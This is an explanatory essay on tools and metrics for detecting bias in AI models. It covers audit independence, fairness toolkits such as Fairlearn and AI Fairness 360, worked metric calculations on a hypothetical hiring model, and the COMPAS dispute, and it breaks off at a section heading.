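# Bias detection tools for AI models and the lack of standard metrics and audit procedures

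## What model bias is and who tests for it

Bias in a machine-learning model is a systematic difference in how the model treats groups of people. A hiring model might recommend men more often than women with similar records, or a face-analysis system might make more mistakes on dark-skinned faces than on light-skinned ones. Bias detection tools are software for measuring these differences, usually by comparing a model's decisions or errors across groups. Developers use them to test models before release, employers and banks use them on models they have bought, and auditors, journalists and academics use them to test models from outside these organizations.

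These models screen job applicants and tenants, set insurance premiums and estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Surveys show that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Yet the people who test the models have no common rule for what to measure or which results should concern them. This is partly because "bias" covers several faults with different causes, and partly because the word can mean either a statistical finding or a legal one.

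### How a model comes to treat groups differently

A developer builds a predictive model by feeding past cases to a learning algorithm. Each case has features, such as a person's schooling and previous jobs, and a label, which is the outcome the model is to predict. The algorithm finds patterns that connect features to label and applies them to new people. The model can end up favouring one group even if nobody intended it to. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue that "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to help anyone repair a model. They name six sources of harm, ranging from the state of the world before anyone collects data to the use of the finished product. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) reports that a later version of the framework adds a seventh source, modelling choices that widen gaps in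 performance.

Skewed training data can bias a model. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images that researchers use to train image classifiers, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as India or Pakistan. Even a perfectly representative sample contains few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Accurate data can also cause problems. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show more women. Which result is biased depends on what a search engine should do, and software can't determine that.

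A badly chosen target is harder to spot, because more data does not help. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women and the problem shrinks. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that rarely recommends women, and nothing changes. His model was trained to predict people's ratings of job candidates, which are only a stand-in for ability. If the raters marked women down, more ratings from them repeat the error. Real models often use stand-ins too. Police forecasting systems use arrests to stand for crime, although police make more arrests where they patrol more. Admissions models use grades to stand for success at college. During the COVID-19 pandemic, when pupils could not sit proper exams, past school performance stood in for their ability, and *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI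 biases* (2024) cites the result as a case of unfair measurement.

Deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination, seldom prevents bias because other features carry the same information. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a person's status as a foreign worker, which can indirectly reflect race. Such features are called proxies, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, cites them as the reason that ignoring the attribute fails to produce equal treatment. Deletion can also do harm. Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, a blood measure whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model that ignores ethnicity and sex may work poorly for everyone.

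Proxies are at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for other employers. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that the software can reject applicants based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits. That reply alone does not rule out bias through proxies, because an employment gap could stand in for a protected trait without being one. Testing the software's outcomes is necessary to find out whether it does.

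Some bias appears only once people use a model, so tests run before release will not catch it. Courts have used tools that predict reoffending to help set sentence lengths, although nobody had built or tested the tools for that purpose. Staff may also go from consulting a model to following it automatically, a change that *ECHO* (2025) links to misuse and over-reliance on the outputs. A model's use can also alter the data that later models learn from. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely, they record more mistakes in that group, and the record then seems to justify watching the group even more closely.

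### A disparity is not yet discrimination

A bias test produces a number, such as the gap between the rates at which a model selects two groups. Discrimination is a conclusion that a court or regulator reaches by applying a law to the facts. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms and found that the two ideas differ widely. Machine-learning researchers usually treat bias as a difference in a computable metric. US law recognizes two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group, and a plaintiff need not prove intent.

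Even under disparate impact, the gap only requires the employer to justify it, as *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains. An employer that shows a sound business reason may still lose if an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity was available. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) infers that once software can reduce a model's disparity at low cost and without much loss of accuracy, an employer might become liable for failing to use it. European law similarly allows indirect discrimination if the deployer of a system can offer a proportionate justification. Direct discrimination, which does not require intent, is almost never lawful there, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that some algorithmic bias belongs in that stricter category. The same gap can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how it arose and which rule applies.

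The four-fifths rule, the best-known number in the field, shows how easily people confuse disparity with discrimination. Under this US rule of thumb for hiring, if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, that counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that issued the rule in its guidelines, has warned that it may be inappropriate in some circumstances. Chien and colleagues think machine-learning papers rely on it far too heavily. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) is more cautious, treating a disparity as a possible reason to ask whether discrimination has occurred. Where groups really differ, as age groups do in financial services, forcing their results to match could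 harm the group the law protects.

Legal standards can also change while the statistics stay the same. In July 2026 the US Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Private lawsuits continue. In June 2026 a federal judge let most of the claims against Workday go forward, under California law and the federal ban on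 disability discrimination. The ruling lets the plaintiffs try to prove their case, but it is not a finding that the software discriminated.

### Third-party tools and third-party audits

The term "third-party" is used for both software and audits, and the two uses have little to do with each other. A third-party tool is software made by someone other than the developer or user of the model being tested. Many are toolkits, libraries or platforms that compute fairness metrics and often offer ways to reduce bias. A bank that runs another firm's toolkit on a credit model it built is using a third-party tool, but the audit is still the bank's own, because its staff decide what to measure, see the results first and choose whether anyone else sees them.

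Audits are classified by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own model. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a contract with that organisation, either as a customer checking a supplier's product or as a contractor hired to do the audit. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both the model's developer and its user.

Usage is less settled than those definitions suggest, especially when a developer pays an outside firm to test its model. General auditing practice would call this a first-party audit. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft from the international standards body ISO, puts audits on behalf of the organisation itself in that class, and *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, from the US standards institute ANSI, does the same for audits by external consultants. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues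 (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, class the hired firm as a second party, which may be tempted to please the client. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people would simply say "third party". "Second party" can also mean a different team within the same company, as in *Pragmatic auditing* (2024).

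Disagreement over terms has had practical effects. pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, funded a study in which outside researchers examined its code and tested the system on deliberately biased data. Several pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community that had hosted the paper objected in an open letter. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which recounts the episode, classifies the work as a second-party audit.

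Testing for bias involves a trade-off between access and independence. Internal teams can inspect the model and its data and are well placed to get faults fixed, but they seldom publish their findings. In one exception that became public in 2018, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Outsiders can publish what they like but often have little access to the model or its data. ProPublica journalists were still able to show that a score US courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in work on the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems. Most third-party assessments there rely on public information, while the companies with fuller information are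 "checking their own homework". Workday's assurance that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups is a first-party claim that may well be true, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the tests. Which auditors count as independent, and what they may see, are matters for the rules on auditing.

### What a bias test measures

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a model to screen 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Of these, 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified for the job.

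| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified and selected (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives) | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified and selected (false positives) | 4 | 7 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 36 | 63 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

A "positive" here is an applicant the model selects. It is a true positive if the applicant is qualified and a false positive if not. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, which in this case is being qualified. It is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, qualified or not. It is 52% in group A (48 plus 4) and 31% in group B (24 plus 7).

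The table relies on certain knowledge of who was qualified, which an auditor rarely has. A real test would need a stand-in, perhaps the job ratings people earned after they were hired. Using ratings brings back the problem of the badly chosen target, and the employer has no ratings for the people it turned away.

Testing whether this model is biased involves four decisions. The first is which metric to use. The model selects applicants from the two groups at very different rates, but it selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each, so the result depends on the metric. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* finds no clear guidelines for choosing between metrics, and notes that legal requirements or an organisation's habits often determine the choice. The second decision is which groups to compare. A and B might be men and women, or people under and over 40, and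 a tester could also divide applicants by both sex and age.

The results of a bias test also depend on the data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic records, because they never collected them, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. An unrepresentative test set can also hide a fault. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard test sets for face analysis, so a system could do badly on this group with little effect on its overall score.

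The last of the four choices is the threshold at which a gap becomes a concern. Some practitioners require the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, while others accept a difference of up to 10%, according to *I think this is fair* (2025). If the 10% means percentage points, the example fails both tests. But selection rates of 60% and 49% would pass only the first test, and rates of 10% and 6% would pass only the second. A law or contract may fix one or more of these choices for a particular use, but no general rule fixes them for all bias tests.

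## What bias detection software does and how practitioners use it

Bias detection software leaves these four decisions to the user and does the counting and division that follow. Many beginners skip the decisions and run every available metric.

### One run of a toolkit

Suppose the employer with the 200 applicants tests its model with Fairlearn, a free Python library that grew out of a project at Microsoft Research. The employer prepares a file with one row per applicant and three columns: the model's decision, whether the applicant was actually qualified, and the applicant's group. The test needs the group column even if the model never uses it. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* points out that without data on race, a tester will struggle to see how a model affects people of different races.

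The user then names some metrics. Fairlearn splits the file by group, applies each metric to each part and returns the results, which would look something like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | B divided by A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | 52% | 31% | 21 points | 0.60 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.00 |
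| Share of all decisions that were right | 84% | 87% | 3 points | 1.04 |

Anyone who runs the same metrics on the same file will get the same figures, and the software saves a great deal of work when there are a dozen groups and a million rows. But it cannot check whether the "qualified" column is right, and if the employer has no column for disability, the results won't cover disability. The tester still has to decide which row of the results table matters and reach a verdict.

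Some toolkits also have algorithms that try to shrink a gap the user has picked by changing the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Say the employer wants the ratio of selection rates to reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from group A. The model must then select 42 people from group B instead of 31. Only 30 people in that group are qualified, so at least 12 of the 42 would be unqualified, compared with 7 now. (If the employer's records understate how many people in group B are qualified, fewer of them would really be unqualified.) An algorithm can try to hit the target with as few errors as possible, but the employer has to decide whether the target justifies those errors. The employer must also choose the algorithm, since Fairlearn has no automated tool to help with that.

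Other developers have automated part of the search. *Fairkit-learn*, by Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, describes a toolkit that evaluates thousands of models and shows the user a small set with the best available trade-offs between fairness and quality. In a test with 54 students, those who used the toolkit built models with a better balance of the two than those who used IBM's AI Fairness 360 or scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. The toolkit's developers ran the test themselves, so someone else needs to repeat it. Users also still have to choose a measure of fairness before the toolkit can show them any trade-offs.

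### The main toolkits in 2026

Most toolkits follow this routine, but they differ in which inputs they accept, whether they try to correct any bias they find, and whether they are still maintained. The release dates in the table come from a June 2026 comparison by the maintainers of Fairlearn.

| Toolkit | What it takes in | What it measures | Remedies | Last sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
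| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Datasets and predictions, in Python or R | More than 70 metrics | Before, during and after training | Release, April 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Predictions of any classification or regression model | Any standard performance metric, split by group | Several algorithms | Release, June 2026 |
| Aequitas (University of Chicago) | Predictions and outcomes | Gaps between groups, set out in audit reports | Adjusts outputs | Release, February 2026 |
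| Fairness Indicators (Google) | Models in Google's TensorFlow software | Performance on each slice of the data | Not its purpose | Release, June 2026 |
| What-If Tool (Google) | A trained model and sample data | Subgroups, which the user explores on screen | Not its purpose | Release, October 2021 |
| LiFT (LinkedIn) | Very large datasets | Bias in training data and models | Yes | Code change, May 2023 |
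| MAI-BIAS (EU-funded) | Datasets and models | More than 30 modules, some from third parties | Guidance in some modules | Project ended, October 2025 |
| FairBench (EU-funded) | Data from many machine-learning libraries | Measures the user builds from simpler parts | Not its purpose | Project ended, October 2025 |

Amazon's SageMaker Clarify measures bias in a customer's training data and in a trained model's predictions. It does not fit the table well because customers rent it as a managed service in Amazon's cloud instead of installing a release.

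AI Fairness 360 has the broadest range of methods, but its upkeep is a concern. IBM launched it in 2018 with nine algorithms for reducing bias, all from the wider research community, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. It later moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. People still download it more than 21,000 times a month, but Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists only two code changes over a year and 210 open issues. The toolkit supports Python versions up to 3.11, while Fairlearn requires 3.11 or later, so a tester who wants to run both in one setup must use Python 3.11.

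LinkedIn built LiFT for datasets too large for one machine, on top of the data-processing system Spark. LinkedIn's setup instructions still recommend Spark 2.3.0, which dates from 2018, and the code has not changed since May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. This neglect makes LiFT hard to run alongside current software, though its answers may still be perfectly good because the formula for a selection rate does not go out of date.

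The two newest tools come from MAMMOth, a three-year, EU-funded research project. MAI-BIAS is a desktop application for people who would rather not write code. The user loads a dataset and a model, then picks an analysis. FairBench is a library for programmers. It handles several attributes at once, each with many values, whereas a simpler tool might compare only men with women. Both are still free to download, but their future upkeep is uncertain because the project ended on 31 October 2025, according to MAMMOth's *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*. The project's researchers warn above the sample reports in *Fairness Analysis Examples*, "Always be mindful of fairness-washing!", meaning the use of a favourable test to make a model look fairer than it is.

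Most toolkits suit tabular data, meaning rows and columns like the applicant file. Fairlearn's developers have not looked at images or text, but its metrics work on any model that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number, so a tester could use them on a face-recognition system by listing its right and wrong matches. The metrics are much less useful for output that nobody has scored, such as a chatbot's answer or a job reference written by a model. Developers have begun to build tools for language models. FairBench works with some language-model software, according to mever-team's *FairBench*. Oracle's *Release Notes* state that in March 2025 the company added metrics to its own toolkit that test whether a language model is more toxic when it discusses one group than another. LangFair and FairLMs are separate packages for language models.

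### What commercial audit firms sell

Companies also sell bias testing, usually alongside other services. Holistic AI, for example, offers custom risk audits, a platform for managing the risks and legal compliance of a client's AI systems, and bias audits for employers subject to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires such audits for some hiring software. These services may be worth paying for if a company has no data scientists, because the vendor does work that a free toolkit leaves to its user, including choosing a metric when the law does not specify one.

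Outsiders can check very little of a commercial bias audit. Anyone with the data can repeat a Fairlearn test and read the code that produced each figure, but readers of a commercial audit usually have neither the client's model nor its applicant records, so they cannot recompute the results or find out which groups the auditor left out. They also cannot tell how many clients kept a bad result to themselves. Holistic AI describes its bias audits as "fully independent and impartial", although Hartmann and colleagues class a firm hired by its client as a second party.

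Outside endorsements can be weaker than they look. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. When the OECD accepted several of Holistic AI's products, the company announced them as "approved". But developers can submit their own tools, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* carries a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the contents. According to the same page, OECD staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity. Both statements can be true if staff check a tool's description without testing the tool, in which case a listing is no evidence that a bias audit works.

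### What practitioners do with a toolkit

Early research on toolkits relied on practitioners' memories and opinions. Lee and Singh (2021) compared six open-source toolkits and used interviews, focus groups and a survey to find where the toolkits fell short of users' needs. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed practitioners using toolkits. They recruited people who had faced fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a toolkit. Forty-one replied and eleven finished the study. Each built a model to decide which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools most needed tutoring, then tried AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn while thinking aloud.

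The participants wanted help fitting the analysis to their own cases and explaining it to colleagues without technical training. Some misused the toolkits, largely because their employers gave them little time for fairness work. Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section and only 21 completed all of it. Both toolkits have changed since 2022, so complaints about particular features may no longer apply, but software updates don't give practitioners more time for fairness work.

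In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found signs that toolkits can make people think harder about bias, but can also turn the work into a box-ticking exercise. They interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom 11 already knew Fairlearn, 9 knew AI Fairness 360 and 10 had no practical experience with fairness metrics. All of them worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten novices then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services.

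The novices had not readily considered fairness in the first task, but the tutorial led them to discuss in the second whether the model's outputs might be unfair and how to trade fairness against accuracy. However, 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically. They ran every available metric without asking what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once a few metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten people without experience did this, as did four of the nine with some and two of the eleven with the most. The groups are too small to give reliable percentages, and the participants were volunteers, some of them recruited from the toolkits' own online forums. People with less interest in fairness might well do worse.

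How carefully practitioners used the tools depended partly on whom they had talked to. All ten participants who had spent time with fairness researchers or with teams from several disciplines chose their metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly from the code looked at all of them without reflecting on what they meant. The choice of toolkit made no notable difference to how people thought about harm. Balayn and colleagues also saw no effect, good or bad, on how much people considered harms beyond unfair outputs, for example by asking whether a hospital should build the model at all.

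Public code provides some evidence, which interviews cannot, of whether people keep testing after the researcher has left. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 actually used one. Some of these projects were for learning, while others dealt with real problems in law, business and health care. Their developers mostly compared whole groups and paid less attention to subgroups, although specialist tools such as humancompatible.detect search for disadvantaged ones. Use of both bias measurement and mitigation grew over time.

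*Fairness Set and Forgotten*, by Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, used a stricter search. They checked 1,096 candidate GitHub projects by hand and kept only the 20 that were practical applications, which had 5,777 recorded code changes between them. Developers of these projects tended to add fairness measurements early and then rarely change them. They seldom added algorithms to reduce bias, and when they did, they added them late and the code did not last long. The two studies may differ on mitigation because Das and colleagues kept projects made for learning, where the purpose is to try out algorithms.

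Cannavale and colleagues infer that developers do little continuous monitoring of fairness. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that mitigation is rare, because a measurement that nobody has edited in two years may still run every time someone retrains the model. It is also hard to generalise from 20 open-source projects to banks and large employers, which keep their code private. The findings do suggest that freely available toolkits have not made bias testing routine in public machine-learning projects.

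### Why the same complaints recur

Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 posts by the 13 libraries' developers and users about problems with the software. The most prominent problems were that people could not get the software to install or run properly, and that they did not know which method to use or what fairness meant in their own case.

The installation problems mostly come from dependencies, the other software packages that a toolkit relies on. AI Fairness 360 needs particular versions of many packages, which can clash with those installed for other projects, and its developers strongly recommend keeping it in a separate environment. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, report that fairness testing tools in general suffer from broken dependencies and thin documentation, and that only a small fraction meet minimal standards of usability. Many also handle only narrow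 types of problem, such as yes-or-no predictions. The researchers had a reason to stress the faults of existing tools because they were introducing an alternative, a chatbot that helps testers plan fairness tests, but their complaints match what users posted.

More money for maintenance would solve much of this, but it would help less with choosing a metric. Toolkit developers do give advice. AI Fairness 360's developers acknowledge that its many options "may be confusing" and link to guidance, and Fairlearn has a detailed user guide. But developers cannot know which law applies to a user's hiring model, or whether a particular hospital should worry more about missed patients or false alarms. A toolkit could prompt users to answer these questions before it displays any numbers. Interviews by Balayn and colleagues at Delft suggest this might help, since participants began to reflect on their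 choice of metric once an interviewer asked about specific cases.

### Disputed measures in official guidance

Governments and international bodies also recommend bias tools, and they have not always checked the methods those tools contain. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed such guidance for the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit. Of the more than 30 items they examined from around the world, 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool, which ranges from questionnaires to software. From academic papers published between 2017 and 2023, they identified three measures that scholars had criticised: the four-fifths rule, when applied to AI without regard to context, and SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output. *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, by Andrews, explains that SHAP and LIME can mislead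 when people use them to explain a complex model as a whole.

Seven of the 18 tools (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three measures. Kaye and Dixon also counted any tool that named a software package based on the four-fifths rule.

| Publisher | Governance tool | Bias measures flagged | Explanation methods flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Veritas fairness methodology | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 | SHAP, LIME |
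| Singapore's media and technology regulator | AI Verify | AI Fairness 360 | SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | AI accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | None |
| OECD | Catalogue of tools and metrics | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, BlackBoxAuditing | SHAP, LIME and relatives |
| Chile's procurement agency | Terms for buying AI | None | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Data science handbook | None | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
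| NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank | Responsible AI paper | None | SHAP, LIME |

Kaye and Dixon's review does not establish that official catalogues generally recommend faulty bias tests, and press coverage made the problem sound worse than it is. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* said that more than a third of the tools included "faulty fixes". For bias measurement the count is four out of 18, and only one of those four names the four-fifths rule directly. The other three were counted because they mention a package connected with the rule. The US Government Accountability Office only gave AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider. Kaye and Dixon object to that package because the documentation for one of its mitigation algorithms cites research that uses the 80% threshold, but a user could run dozens of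 the package's metrics without using that algorithm.

The underlying concern is still valid. Under the US hiring guidelines behind the 80% threshold, which the EEOC is now rescinding, a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact and a larger one might not. Programmers coded the threshold without those qualifications, and the code then spread to other countries and other kinds of decisions. A lender in Singapore, for example, has no particular reason to treat a ratio of 0.79 differently from one of 0.81.

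The OECD largely accepted the criticism. Fifteen entries in its catalogue involved the disputed measures; three were bias packages and the rest were explanation methods. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's working party on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and endorsed none. She said it was working on a way for people to report problems with a listed tool. Dixon, who had helped create the catalogue, told VentureBeat that the OECD was willing to work on improvements.

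Part of the difficulty is how the OECD adds tools to its catalogue. Besides taking submissions, it automatically collects popular open-source projects from GitHub, uses ChatGPT to fill in some descriptive fields, and reviews the entries for data quality. AI Fairness 360 has more than 2,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, but popularity is a poor guide to whether a measure suits a given purpose or whether anyone maintains it. Kaye and Dixon want every tool to have a label that gives its developer, release date, funding source, any validation results, and the contexts in which people should and should not use it. For software that applies the 80% threshold, the label could include a note that the threshold was written for hiring in the United States.

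## Fairness metrics and why they give different answers

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, but most of the common ones are calculated from the same four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). They differ mainly in whether they cover all applicants, only the qualified ones, or only those the model selected. Two auditors who use different metrics can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

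### Four metrics on one hiring model

In group A, the hypothetical employer's model selected 48 of the 60 qualified applicants and 4 of the 40 unqualified ones. In group B, it selected 24 of the 30 qualified applicants and 7 of the 70 unqualified ones.

Demographic parity, which Ferrara calls statistical parity, requires the same selection rate in every group:

Selection rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

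The rates are 52% and 31%, so the model fails the test. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, here 0.31 / 0.52 = 0.60. Neither calculation uses the "qualified" column, so an auditor can run the test on the day the employer makes its decisions, and biased job ratings can't distort the result. But an employer could pass by choosing the best people from group A and choosing people from group B at random.

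Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), covers only people who truly have the outcome. It requires an equal true positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

The model selects 48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so it passes.

Equalized odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition, an equal false positive rate (FPR). This is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects:

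FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

That gives 4 of 40 and 7 of 70, or 10% in each group, so the model passes again. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of fairness metrics, but mistakenly defines equalized odds as equal true positive and false negative rates, instead of equal true positive and false positive rates. Because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, this definition is equivalent to equal opportunity. It would miss a model that approved unqualified applicants from only one group.

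Predictive parity covers the people the model selected. It requires an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of them who are qualified:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

In group A this is 48 of 52, or 92%, and in group B it is 24 of 31, or 77%. The model fails.

| Metric | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 52% | 31% | Fails |
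| Equal opportunity | TPR | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Passes |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 92% | 77% | Fails |

The model fails on both measures, appearing too hard on group B by selection rate but too lenient by predictive value. Closing one gap tends to widen the other. If the employer selected 42 people from group B, enough to lift the impact ratio above 0.8, the predictive value for that group would be at most 71% (30 of 42).

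### Why no threshold removes the conflict

Most models produce a score, and the employer selects everyone above some threshold. Whenever base rates differ between groups, no threshold can satisfy every metric, for purely arithmetic reasons.

Write p for a group's base rate, the share of it that is qualified. The selection rate is then p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between their selection rates must be:

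(p of group A − p of group B) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection at finding qualified people.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found a similar conflict between predictive parity and equalized odds, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Take a group of N people. It has p × N qualified members, so the number of true positives is TPR × p × N. The definition of PPV means that there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N unqualified people gives the false positive rate:

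FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The figures in the table fit the formula, which gives 1.5 × (4/48) × 0.8 = 0.10 for group A and (3/7) × (7/24) × 0.8 = 0.10 for group B.

The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 1.5 for group A and about 0.43 for group B. If the groups had the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates would therefore differ by a factor of 3.5. Suppose the employer wants selected applicants from group B to be as likely to be qualified as those from group A, while still selecting all 24 of the qualified group B applicants it selects now. The model could then select only two unqualified applicants from group B. Predictive parity would hold, but the false positive rate would be 3% in group B and 10% in group A.

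The formula holds at every threshold, even if each group has its own. (Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex.) Leaving aside models that select no qualified people, PPV, FPR and the false negative rate can all be equal across groups only if the groups have the same base rate or the model never selects an unqualified person, which gives both groups a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero.

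### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to an argument about COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica had tested, which runs from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their published counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants give these rates:

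| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows of the table. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the bottom row in a reply by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. A high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and Northpointe argued that unequal error rates should be expected when the groups reoffend at different rates.

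Both sides' calculations were correct, and Chouldechova's formula shows how much of the gap the base rates can explain. If both groups have a PPV of 61% and a TPR of 63%, close to the tool's overall figures, the formula gives a false positive rate of 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That is a gap of 17 points, compared with the actual 21. Any tool of similar accuracy that satisfied predictive parity and equal opportunity would have had a gap of about 17 points.

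The formula gives no reason to prefer predictive parity to equal error rates, so it doesn't settle the argument in Northpointe's favour. It also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica counted people as reoffending when police booked them into jail for a new offence. If police arrest Black people for things they overlook in white people, the recorded base rates exaggerate the real difference in reoffending, and some of the predictions counted as false positives and negatives were not really errors.

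ProPublica's data also contained an error. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the journalists had kept some reoffenders whom their two-year cut-off should have excluded, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the error lowers the predictive values, but ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive and false negative rates barely change. Those rates are calculated separately for people who did and did not reoffend.

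### Calibration and the conflict inside the scores
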